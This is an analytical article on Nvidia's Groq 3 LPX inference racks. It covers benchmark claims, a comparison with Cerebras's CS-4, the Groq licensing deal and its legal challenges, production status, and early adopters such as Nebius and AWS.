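The speed chosen for the comparison matters as much as the hardware. In the earlier model of batching, a pass for b users reads W + b×K bytes, where W is the size of the weights and K the size of one user's cache. Suppose every user must get s tokens per second from a machine with memory bandwidth B. The machine then has 1/s seconds per pass, which limits the number of users, and its total output is at most

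total tokens per second = (B − s×W) ÷ K

Output falls linearly as s rises. It reaches zero at s = B/W, where reading the weights takes all the available time, leaving none to read any user's cache.

Now take an older system with a limit of 425 tokens per second and a newer one with three times the bandwidth per megawatt. In this table, 100 stands for the older system's output per megawatt when speed hardly matters:

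| Speed for each user | Older system | Newer system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 88 | 288 | 3.3 |
| 200 tokens/s | 53 | 253 | 4.8 |
| 300 tokens/s | 29 | 229 | 7.8 |
| 400 tokens/s | 6 | 206 | 35 |
| 420 tokens/s | 1 | 201 | 171 |

The newer system leads by 200 in every row, so the ratio rises sharply only because the older system's output falls almost to zero. These numbers are invented, with the limit of 425 chosen to give a ratio of 35. Real racks reach their limits sooner because their chips also have to combine results, but the ratio behaves the same way.

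Nvidia's figure of 35 is mostly evidence that a GB200 rack is poorly suited to serving a model of this size at 400 tokens per second. Even if the figure is correct, it could be useless to a company that sells chat at 50 tokens per second.

The ratio also reflects two changes, newer GPUs and the addition of LPX. A buyer deciding whether to add LPX would want to compare NVL72 racks with and without it, at the same speed and total power. Nvidia's March post does not give a throughput ratio for that comparison.

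### What Rubin racks achieve without LPX

Two benchmarks give some idea of how much the GPUs contribute on their own. SemiAnalysis launched AgentX on August 24, the day of the LPX announcement. It tests how well hardware serves coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). It replays recorded Claude Code sessions turn by turn, including the pauses while tools run, so each conversation's cache takes up memory even when the model is idle.

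Nvidia ran AgentX on a Vera Rubin NVL72 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At 160 tokens per second per user, the system delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72. The test did not use LPX, which Nvidia mentions only at the end of its post as a way to reach higher speeds.

Koparkar (2026) adds in an Nvidia blog post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, that tokens cost 35 times less on the new rack than on GB300. Unlike the 35-times figure for LPX, this one measures cost instead of throughput, uses a different older rack as its baseline and involves no LPUs.

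MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry group MLCommons, sends coding and office tasks to a model and checks the tool calls it generates against reference values. Nvidia (2026) reported its results for version 1.0 in November. The headline comparison uses Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
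| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Total tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

The last row gives a ratio of 11, which Nvidia states as "over 10x". The Rubin result is provisional. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) says the comparison was made at the same response speed.

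The older system was again at a disadvantage because it handled only one request per GPU, which gave it almost no benefit from batching, while each Rubin GPU handled 32. A differently tuned GB300 entry might have narrowed the gap, since Nvidia's AgentX post reports that GB300 can reach about 215 tokens per second per user on the same model. That figure is not directly comparable with the MLPerf result, because MLPerf's per-user speed includes the wait for the first token.

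Here too, Nvidia credits the results to NVL72 racks and does not mention an LPX system. LPX is meant for speeds far above the threshold of 50 tokens per second, so its absence is unsurprising. MLCommons (2026) accepts new results on a rolling basis, so Nvidia could submit LPX at any time.

vLLM (2026), an open-source model-serving project that worked with Nvidia, reported a smaller gain in October. It found that Rubin had 7.8 times the throughput per GPU of GB200 on AgentX at matched interactivity. Based on the MLPerf power figures, a Rubin GPU draws about 2.5 times as much power as a GB300 GPU. If the gap to GB200 is similar, the gain is only about three times per megawatt. The software was still an early version, and Nvidia's 30 is an "up to" figure at a chosen speed. Even so, data centers will probably see a gain well below 30 times over much of the curve.

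### Ten times the revenue

In its March post, Nvidia also projected that Vera Rubin alone could bring in up to five times as much revenue per megawatt as GB200, and up to ten times as much with LPX.

The calculation multiplies projected throughput by estimated prices in several tiers, which rise with token speed. For the fastest tier, More Than Moore reported from Nvidia's March conference that the company had in mind customers willing to pay $100 or more per million tokens. Huang's chart showed that tier at 800 to 1,000 tokens per second, faster than Rubin racks alone can deliver.

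At $100 per million tokens, one stream of 1,000 tokens per second would earn $3.15 million in a year if customers bought every token. A stream of 50 tokens per second at $10 per million would earn about $16,000, but the operator can run far more of the slow streams on the same electricity. If fast tokens sell for ten times as much, they earn more per megawatt as long as a megawatt produces more than a tenth as many of them as it would slow tokens.

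This also explains how 35 times the tokens can bring only ten times the revenue. Suppose an operator of GB200 racks earned a sixth of its revenue from very fast tokens and the rest from slower ones. If output of the fast tokens rose 35-fold and output of the slower ones fivefold, with prices unchanged, total revenue would rise tenfold. Nvidia's actual mix of tiers may be quite different.

The assumed price looks more plausible than it did in March, because OpenAI now charges $120 per million output tokens for its Ultrafast tier. But Nvidia's existing GPUs ran an earlier version of that tier, so an operator may be able to charge such prices without LPX. The volume assumption is weaker, because the projection requires enough customers to keep the fast tier busy. If many operators install LPX, competition will also push the price down. The projection covers only revenue, not the cost of the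 racks.

### What extra speed costs in efficiency

On the performance curves from Hot Chips, moving more work to LPUs raises speed per user by up to five times but lowers total output per watt. According to ServeTheHome, the former Groq engineers call the fast end of the curves "ludicrous mode".

Because the batches are small, few users share the electricity. More Than Moore mentions an analyst's unconfirmed figure of 600 watts per LP30, which would be 154 kilowatts for the 256 chips in a rack. At that power, the 11,000 tokens per second in Nvidia's stage demonstration, on a model with 31 billion weights, would be about 70 tokens per second per kilowatt. As a very rough comparison, the Rubin GPUs in the MLPerf test produced 410 tokens per second per kilowatt on a model 90 times larger.

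Each user in the MLPerf test got only 50 tokens per second, and 11,000 may not be the most an LPX rack can produce, so the gap is not a fair comparison of the two machines. Still, it suggests why Nvidia recommends keeping bulk work, such as batch document processing or content moderation, on Rubin GPUs.

### Racks, megawatts and dollars

An LPX rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so the number of racks a model needs depends mainly on the size of its weights. These are the minimum numbers if all the weights stay in SRAM:

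| Model | Weights | LPX racks at 8 bits | LPX racks at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS enlarged by Nvidia | 2 trillion | 16 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 22 | 11 |

The 8-bit column applies to the LP30. The other column would apply to the LP35, its planned 4-bit successor, if that chip has the same amount of memory.

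Nvidia's example model, with 2 trillion weights, therefore needs 16 racks, or 4,096 chips. The weights would fill 98% of the SRAM, leaving very little for instructions and intermediate results, so an operator might need a seventeenth rack. Running attention on the GPUs hardly changes the count, because the feed-forward layers hold nearly all the weights. If LPX runs only a small draft model, one rack or less may be enough.

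No reliable figure exists for the power consumption of an LPX rack. Nvidia advertises the product by throughput per megawatt, but its specification table does not list rack power. If each chip draws 600 watts, which is unconfirmed, 16 racks would need about 2.5 megawatts for the LPUs alone.

The evidence is better for Vera Rubin NVL72. The MLPerf run used 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, which comes to 227 kilowatts for a full rack of 72. *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026), a report by the analyst firm Futurum, puts racks of this class at 240 to 250 kilowatts.

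Huang suggested giving Groq chips a quarter of the space for coding. At that ratio, 16 LPX racks would stand beside 48 NVL72 racks, and the installation would use about 14 megawatts. Operators can choose a different ratio, but running a very large model on LPX is clearly a project for companies that buy dozens of racks.

Nvidia has not published a price for LPX either, so nobody outside the company and its customers can work out what a token from the machine costs.

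### Cerebras's CS-4

On August 18, six days before Nvidia's announcement, Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a rack with three of its wafer-sized chips. Cerebras (2026) said the first systems would ship that quarter. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes the chip as the same 5-nanometer wafer used in the CS-3, running at twice the clock speed because the new rack can supply much more power and remove the resulting heat.

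By memory size, a CS-4 rack and an LPX rack are nearly equal:

| | Groq 3 LPX rack | Cerebras CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 chips | 3 wafers |
| SRAM | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | about 40 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Delay between processors | about 0.35 µs | 2 µs or more |
| Power | Not published | 125 to 135 kW |
| Racks for 2 trillion 8-bit weights | 16 | 16 |

The CS-4's power figure comes from Xie and colleagues. Futurum gives a slightly wider range of 120 to 140 kilowatts, about half the power of a Vera Rubin rack.

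Cerebras and Nvidia divide models differently. A Cerebras wafer is large enough to hold whole layers, so Cerebras places successive layers on successive wafers and each token passes through them in order. Nvidia's LPX splits every layer among many chips. The total delay can still be similar. For example, a token that crosses 20 wafers at 2 microseconds each spends 40 microseconds on the crossings, while Gemma's 120 exchanges on LPX, at 0.35 microseconds each, take 42 microseconds.

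Xie and colleagues believe that slow connections between wafers prevent Cerebras from spreading one layer's experts over several wafers, because every token would have to travel out and back in every layer. So far, each layer's experts have fit on one wafer, even for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cerebras advertises more than 4,400 tokens per second per user for its CS-4 on GPT-OSS 120B, compared with LPX's 3,431 on Gemma, but the models are too different for a direct comparison. GPT-OSS uses about 5 billion weights per token and has 36 layers, while Gemma uses 31 billion and has 60. Per layer, LPX took 4.9 microseconds for each token and the CS-4 took 6.3. This small advantage for LPX may not be real, because either result may have involved a draft model. Futurum notes that nobody has disclosed the number of wafers, the input length or the number of users behind the Cerebras figure.

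Cerebras's claim of "up to 30 times faster" than GPUs has the same weakness as Nvidia's ratios. It implies that the GPU system runs GPT-OSS at about 147 tokens per second. The model reads so few weights per token that a single Rubin GPU has enough memory bandwidth for thousands of tokens per second, so the comparison must be with a GPU service tuned for many users. Memory speed also matters little past a certain point. One Cerebras wafer has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but the company claims at most a thirtyfold gain.

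The CS-4 weakens Nvidia's claim to be four times faster than any rival on Gemma. If that rival was a CS-3, as ServeTheHome suspects, a CS-4 running twice as fast would cut Nvidia's lead to about twofold. The comparison was out of date almost as soon as Nvidia published it, though customers could not yet use the CS-4 or Nvidia's new machine when Artificial Analysis ran its test.

For large models, Xie and colleagues expect close to 4,000 tokens per second per user from the CS-4 and 2,000 from the CS-3. These look like upper limits, since OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at no more than 750. Xie and colleagues also estimate what it takes to serve DeepSeek V4 Pro with a context of a million tokens:

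- The minimum is about 20 wafers, which can hold the weights only if each takes up 4 bits.
- Serving 256 requests at once takes about 40 wafers, because the KV caches need room as well.
- The cost is over $20 million, with a power demand of 1 megawatt.

The power figure matches 40 of the older CS-3 systems, at 23 kilowatts each. Forty wafers in CS-4 racks would need about 1.7 megawatts. If the $20 million is for 40 wafers, each costs at least half a million dollars, and Xie and colleagues expect that cost to change little with the CS-4. This cost is an analysts' estimate, not a list price, but no comparable figure exists for LPX.

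Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol's context to 256,000 tokens on Cerebras hardware, a quarter of the model's full context, to save memory for KV caches.

### Pairings with AMD and AWS

Cerebras has no GPUs of its own, so it is working with AMD, whose Helios rack competes with NVL72, and with Amazon's cloud business AWS, which designs its own AI chip, Trainium. In both pairings, the partner's hardware handles prefill and Cerebras's wafers handle decode. The CS-4 can exchange data with either partner's hardware over standard Ethernet.

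According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras also says its system can run only the feed-forward layers while the other machine handles attention. The hard part, as in Nvidia's version, would be the frequent data transfers between machines.

AMD and Cerebras claim that their combined system is ten times faster than GPUs alone and has five times the throughput of Cerebras alone. Futurum reports that no production system has yet confirmed this. It also objects that a customer with equipment from Cerebras, AMD and a network supplier has no single company to call when answers slow down. Nvidia sells the GPUs, LPUs, network and software together. For a company that already runs Nvidia racks, having a single supplier may matter more than a difference in tokens per second. A company that already uses Trainium could reach the opposite conclusion.

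Xie and colleagues point out a risk that applies to all these combinations. A buyer sets the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when ordering and must keep it for five years or more, even as workloads change. Reasoning models made decode more important because they generate long chains of thought. Agents then reduced the need for prefill, since most of their input is already in the cache. In an all-GPU data center, the operator can reassign machines between prefill and decode in software.

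An owner of LPX keeps some of that freedom, because Rubin GPUs can decode without it. But the LPUs cannot take over prefill or training if demand for very fast tokens falls short or GPU software becomes fast enough to meet it. Such software is already improving. Xie and colleagues expect TileRT, which lets GPU clusters trade throughput for much higher speed per user, to come close to the speed limit set by HBM but not to match machines that run from SRAM. LPX would then be worth its cost only for customers who need more speed than that limit allows.

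## From the Groq licence to full production

Nvidia announced full production of LPX exactly eight months after it licensed Groq's technology. A new processor usually takes years to get from first design to volume manufacturing. Nvidia was faster because Groq had already spent almost a decade on the design.

Former Google engineers led by Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016, according to Shaik's *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (2026). Ross had worked on Google's own AI chip, the TPU. On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, and that Simon Edwards would become Groq's chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia would build Groq's chip design into future products. Nvidia launched LPX less than three months later,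 at its GTC conference in March 2026.

### A license that resembles a purchase

Most reports put the price at $20 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which summarizes Nvidia's annual report, gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion due at closing and $4 billion within a year. The other $3 billion appears to be Nvidia stock for executives and employees. Shareholders suing over the deal describe it that way, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (Kwon, 2026). Nvidia reported in a quarterly filing (2026) that by July 26, 2026, it had paid $2.9 billion of the later installment and still owed $986 million.

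The deal differs from an ordinary acquisition in several ways:

| | Acquisition | License with hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | The whole company, with its contracts and debts | The right to use the technology |
| Who owns the patents afterwards | The buyer | The original company |
| Employees | Come with the company | Decide one by one whether to accept an offer |
| Who receives the money | The shareholders | The company, and the staff who move |
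| Shareholder vote | Usually necessary | Often not |
| US merger review | Automatic for large deals | Generally not automatic if the license is non-exclusive |

Formally, Groq's deal belongs in the right-hand column, because Groq still exists, owns its technology and may license it to others. But Kwon reports that about 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia, and a chip company is a much weaker competitor without its designers. Techzine's *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it* says not to expect any more chip designs from Groq.

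Nvidia uses the language of a purchase in its own accounts. Of the $17 billion, it recorded $2.5 billion as developed technology and $14.4 billion, or about 85%, as goodwill, The Energy Mag reports. Goodwill is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its separately identifiable assets, and it includes the value of an experienced team. The large share of goodwill suggests that Nvidia cared more about the people and the head start than about the existing designs, although nobody outside Nvidia can break the goodwill down. In the August filing, Nvidia lists the amount it still owes as "accrued purchase consideration", with a footnote saying that it relates to the non-exclusive license.

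The deal can reasonably be called a licence or an acquisition, depending on whether the writer means the contract or its effect. Nvidia called it a "non-exclusive licensing agreement" in its results for the quarter of the deal. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, writes that Nvidia "acquihired" Groq, meaning that it bought the company mainly for its staff. Kazimirov, in *Nvidia's Quasi-Merger With Groq Raises Unique Remedy Concerns*, compares the deal to earlier ones in which Google, Microsoft and Amazon avoided merger rules when dealing with AI startups.

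Techzine considers regulators the main obstacle to an outright purchase. It puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 90%. In 2022, Nvidia had to abandon its $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia that the Groq deal appeared to be structured "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026). Kwon reports that the US Justice Department is also investigating whether the deal bypassed merger review and restricted competition.

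### The shareholders' suit

On October 2, 2026, two former Groq engineers who had held shares in the company sued in Delaware. They allege that Groq's directors handed its technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote and without trying to get the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They say ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars and were left with an empty shell, Kwon reports.

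In their complaint, the plaintiffs object partly to the form of payment. Nvidia paid the $17 billion to Groq as a license fee, so Groq owed tax on it. In a sale of shares, the money would have gone straight to the shareholders. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax could have been as much as $3.6 billion, before any offset for Groq's past losses. The plaintiffs also object that the $3 billion in stock went only to certain executives and employees.

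Groq calls the suit baseless. It says the deal brought substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees, and that it will defend itself vigorously.

Reports differ on whom the engineers sued. Kwon names Nvidia among the defendants, while Law360 lists Groq's directors and a former officer. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) also describes a suit against the board. Law360 specializes in court cases, so its version is probably more reliable.

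Delaware law generally requires a shareholder vote on a merger or on a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. Groq can argue that it sold nothing, since it still owns its patents and can license them again. The engineers can respond that patents are worth little once the people who know how to use them have left. As these reports describe it, the dispute is about who should have received the money and who should have approved the deal. It does not directly threaten Nvidia's right to build LPX.

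### Why Nvidia used an outside design

Nvidia has thousands of chip designers, but it was short of time. Lockwood quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which OpenAI's engineers found Nvidia's chips too slow for Codex, their coding tool, and the waits frustrated users. OpenAI was one of Nvidia's largest customers and was about to sign a deal with Cerebras. If Nvidia had started an LPU project from scratch at that point, Cerebras would have had several years to win over other customers.

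Groq could supply a design that was nearly ready to manufacture. Samsung had started making the chips by March 2026, according to Shaik. Nvidia took no part in the design, which is unsurprising given the short time between the license and the launch.

Nvidia could also add LPX without giving up many GPUs, because the LP30 needs no HBM and Samsung makes it, while TSMC makes the Rubin GPU. No source cited here gives this as a motive, but it would have made the decision easier.

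Before the Groq deal, Nvidia had planned to add a different chip to its Rubin racks. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a GPU designed for prefill and due at the end of 2026. Since memory bandwidth matters less in prefill, CPX was to use GDDR7, which is slower and cheaper than HBM.

Nvidia did not include CPX among the seven chips and five kinds of rack it presented in March. LPX had replaced it as the platform's specialized inference hardware. This is good evidence that Nvidia's priorities had changed, though the lineup alone doesn't show whether it canceled CPX or postponed it.

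The change makes sense for coding agents, which have fairly little new text to prefill at each step. A company that mostly feeds a model long new documents and wants short answers would have gained more from CPX than it will from LPX.

### From Samsung's wafers to Foxconn's racks

Samsung Foundry, which makes chips for other companies, manufactures the LP30 at its Pyeongtaek campus in South Korea, according to Shaik. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, then puts the chips into trays and racks. *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (Mujtaba, 2026), which relies on the Taiwanese outlet UDN and other supply-chain reports, describes Foxconn as the only supplier of the trays and the main assembler of the racks.

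The same article gives the only volume figures for LPX in these reports. They are forecasts from the supply chain, not Nvidia's numbers:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| LPUs | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| LPX racks from Foxconn | 6,000 | 10,000 |

At 256 chips per rack, 6,000 racks need 1.54 million chips and 10,000 need 2.56 million. The two rows match so closely that one was probably calculated from the other, in which case neither is independent evidence for the other. They also leave no chips for other assemblers, which is odd if Foxconn is only the main assembler.

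The factories could plausibly manage these volumes. A 300-millimeter wafer fits about 60 chips as large as the LP30. Samsung would need 25,000 wafers for 1.5 million chips if every chip worked, or about 36,000 if 70% did. If Foxconn built all 6,000 racks in the second half of the year, it would need to finish about 230 a week. Mujtaba reports that Foxconn's chief executive has put its total capacity at more than 1,000 AI racks a week.

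Demand is harder to check. Mujtaba expects 12,000 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in 2026, which would mean one LPX rack for every two NVL72s. Huang suggested a lower share, one for every three, even for data center space devoted to coding. The industry had earlier expected only limited LPX shipments in 2026, so 6,000 racks would be a very large upward revision. That figure is best treated as a production target that may slip, not a count of racks delivered.

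ServeTheHome, by contrast, writes that Nvidia buys the LPUs from Groq because it does not yet produce its own. This is probably wrong if it means that Groq sells finished chips to Nvidia. Shaik says Samsung makes the chips for Nvidia, and Nvidia would have little need for a $17 billion license to the technology if it only wanted to buy chips.

ServeTheHome could be right in a narrower sense, because Groq chose Samsung as its manufacturer before the Nvidia deal, and Nvidia's orders might still go through Groq's original contract. ServeTheHome wrote its report live during the Hot Chips talk and may have meant only that the design came from Groq. The safest description is that Groq designed the chip, Samsung makes it and Nvidia sells it.

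### What "full production" means

Chip companies have no standard definition of full production. It usually means the design is final and has passed its tests, and factories are making the product in quantity for sale instead of as samples. The term doesn't specify a rate, so it could describe a factory that finishes ten racks a week or one that finishes 200.

Nvidia uses the phrase "full production" freely, and had already applied it to the Groq 3 LPU before the August 2026 announcement. Huang used it for Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). By April 2026, Nvidia stated on its LPX product page that the Vera Rubin platform had "seven new chips in full production", one of which is the Groq 3 LPU.

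The spring claim was probably about chips and the August claim about complete racks. Between the two, Nvidia replaced the rack's 32 original trays with 16 larger ones, so the design was apparently still changing. Shaik takes the August news to mean that Samsung had begun full mass production of the chips, but then Nvidia would have announced the same thing twice.

Once a rack is finished, the manufacturer has to ship it. The customer then has to provide power, liquid cooling and network connections, and test the rack with real models before developers can use it. Power alone could cause long delays. If each LP30 draws 600 watts, an unconfirmed figure, 6,000 LPX racks would need more than 900 megawatts for their LPUs.

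Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks began shipping at least about three months after their chips entered full production. Nvidia said the chips were in full production by April, but it only began shipping the racks in the quarter that started on July 27, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces Nvidia's results announcement.

| Stage | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
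|---|---|---|
| Chips in full production | By April 2026 | By April 2026 |
| First shipments | Between July 27 and October 25 | Third quarter of 2026, according to supply-chain reports |
| Running at a cloud company | Five companies named by November | Planned at Nebius for later in 2026 |
| Open to customers | At Oracle and Google Cloud by November | No date in the August announcement |

The gap between full production and shipping could be shorter for LPX, because Nvidia's August claim was about the racks themselves. Mujtaba reported that LPX was shipping ahead of schedule in the third quarter. If so, the first racks left the factory within weeks of the announcement.

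Nvidia tends to be more specific in documents for investors. It wrote in its annual report that it "began shipping production units" of Blackwell Ultra in the second quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which means that finished products left for customers in that quarter. A similar statement about LPX would be much stronger evidence of shipments than the phrase "full production".

### Results since August and the next LPUs

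Nvidia's financial reports since the announcement contain little information about LPX. The August 26 filing lists $31.6 billion of inventory, which Nvidia divides into raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods rather than by product. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, but Nvidia says these are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities across current and future products. Most of that increase probably has little to do with LPUs, whose main memory is on the chip.

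On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and put the shipping of Vera Rubin NVL72 among the three points at the top of its announcement. LPX was not among them, and the item on shipments, which TechPowerUp reproduces, also names only NVL72. The shipping news therefore doesn't confirm that LPX had shipped. Some LPX racks may still have shipped, since a new product could easily be too small to mention beside $107.6 billion of data center revenue.

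*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that these were the first results since Huang's resignation. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track". That presumably includes the next LPUs, but the statement gives no date for any of them.

The next chip is the LP35, the 4-bit model that Nvidia plans for 2027. Mujtaba's forecasts combine it with the LP30, so some of the 1.5 million chips forecast for 2026 may be early LP35s. The LP40 would follow in a new generation of racks that Mujtaba expects to start shipping in 2027. The LP35 would then be Nvidia's newest LPU for only a very short time, so one of the two dates may well slip.

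ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia is developing its own LPUs. The LP40 is more likely than the LP35 to be one of them, since the LP35 seems to be a modest revision of a chip Groq designed before the deal.

Even the modest revision matters to buyers, because 4-bit weights could halve the number of racks a large model needs. Nvidia warns in its annual report that customers may postpone buying new architectures, and anyone planning to run a very large model on LPX has a good reason to wait.

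## Nebius and the other announced adopters

Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, decided to adopt the Groq 3 LPX rather than wait for the 4-bit chip. The company emerged from the Russian internet company Yandex after Russia invaded Ukraine. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* reports its growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

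Nebius plans to offer LPX through Token Factory, its service for running open models. When Nebius launched the service in November 2025, it said Token Factory had more than 60 models and replaced an older service called AI Studio. Customers can pay by the token on shared hardware or rent a "dedicated endpoint", which is capacity that nobody else uses. The banking app Revolut handles up to 1.2 million support tickets a month this way, according to Nebius' *Run open models at production scale*.

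### What Nebius promised

A developer's program sends text and a model name to Token Factory, which chooses the machine that runs the model. Programs will reach LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 racks through this same interface. Nebius therefore describes moving to LPX as "a model-selection change, not a migration", with no new programming tools, supplier or billing. This makes LPX easy to try, and just as easy to stop using if the extra speed isn't worth the price.

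In Nvidia's press release, Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, promises that every step of an agent's loop will feel instant. At the record speed, a 500-token step would take 0.15 seconds to generate, plus the time for prefill and the network. A round trip across the Atlantic takes roughly 0.1 seconds, so a European developer would lose much of the benefit if the racks were in the US.

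Nebius says LPX will support only "a subset of models" at first. It does not name them or give a launch date, a speed or a price. The figure of 3,400 tokens per second in its announcement comes from the test in Nvidia's data center, not on Nebius's hardware. In a heading, Nebius also promises developers the "lowest token cost", which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's performance curves, where the fastest tokens are the least efficient to produce.

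### The position in early December 2026

Nvidia calls Nebius the "first AI cloud to adopt" LPX on the basis of a planned deployment. In the body of its release, Nvidia writes that Nebius "plans to bring" LPX to Token Factory, and Dion Harris of Nvidia expected the racks to go live later in 2026.

Nebius has not announced that LPX is live. The Token Factory product page did not mention LPX in late November, and Nebius's announcement still used the future tense in early December. Nebius has not published a list of models, speed or price for LPX on Token Factory.

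A private trial could still be under way. A public LPX service should appear in Nebius's catalog of models, versions and prices, but the catalog leaves out dedicated endpoints. Nebius is further along with Vera Rubin NVL72, the system paired with LPX. Nebius (2026) said in January that it would offer NVL72 from the second half of the year, and by November Nvidia listed Nebius among the clouds already running those racks. Nebius has less than a month left to meet Harris's timetable for LPX.

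### Nvidia's $2 billion investment

Nvidia is both a supplier to Nebius and an investor in it. On March 11, 2026, Nebius announced that Nvidia would invest $2 billion and that the deal would help Nebius install more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026).

The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought pre-funded warrants for 21,065,936 shares. Nvidia paid nearly all of the roughly $95 per share in advance, so it can acquire the shares for almost no further payment. It also agreed not to sell for six months, and this lockup was still in effect when Nvidia announced Nebius as the first adopter in August.

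The investment is slightly larger than Nebius's revenue of $1.96 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so it could pay for a substantial amount of Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) calls a similar deal in January an example of "circular financing", in which a supplier funds its own customers.

Nebius's financial tie to Nvidia makes its adoption of LPX weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company without one. The adoption is still some evidence, because Nvidia's money does not automatically lead to an order. CoreWeave received the same amount as Nebius, and Nvidia has not named it as an LPX adopter. Nebius also has to find customers for whatever it installs. Neither company gave the number of LPX racks in the August announcements, so the size of Nebius's risk is unclear.

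### Groq as a customer

Groq will buy racks built on technology that it licensed to Nvidia. It kept its cloud service after the deal and, according to Groq (2026), now has 13 data centers and more than six million developers. But it lost many of its chip designers, so LPX is the natural replacement for its older LPUs.

Groq plans to install both LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 with Dell Technologies. In August, Groq became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, certified by Nvidia to build and run data centers to Nvidia's designs. In the announcement, a Dell executive describes infrastructure "customers can use today", but Groq writes about when it "brings" the capacity online and gives no date.

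In June, two months before Nvidia's announcement, Groq (2026) raised $650 million and said the money would help equip its data centers with LPX. Nebius is "first" in Nvidia's order of adopters, but it was not the first company to say publicly that it wanted the racks.

On August 17, Groq announced another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, which brings the two rounds to $1 billion. The deal is still subject to closing conditions, according to the text, although the headline uses the word "closes". Nvidia planned to take part, but SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) notes that Groq did not specify how much Nvidia would invest. If Nvidia invests, it will again be funding a customer for its own racks.

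The new valuation is about half of the $6.9 billion that investors put on Groq in September 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. At that time, Groq still had its founder and its chip team.

Groq expects to grow from 54 megawatts to more than 200 in 2027. If all of the extra 146 megawatts went to LPX and each LPU drew 600 watts, the unconfirmed figure, Groq could run about 950 racks, or fewer if some of that power went to GPUs and cooling. The supply-chain forecast for 2026 alone is 6,000 racks. Nebius could take many racks too, but if that forecast is even roughly right, Nvidia probably has other buyers.

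### AWS and OpenAI

Among the other reported buyers, the evidence is strongest for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck told Reuters in March that AWS's order for a million GPUs also included Groq chips, which AWS would use with six other Nvidia chips for inference. NeuronFeed also reports the purchase and dates Buck's statement to March 19.

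Buck is a named executive with direct knowledge of the sale, but he represents the seller. Neither outlet says how many Groq chips are involved or gives a date for an LPX service. In August, Amazon announced plans for another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, but that figure doesn't cover LPUs. AWS is also working with Cerebras, so it has another way to offer very fast decode.

Five months after Buck's statement, Nvidia called Nebius the first AI cloud to adopt LPX, which may seem odd. Nvidia may use "AI cloud" only for specialists such as Nebius and CoreWeave, or it may count companies as adopters only when they announce a service.

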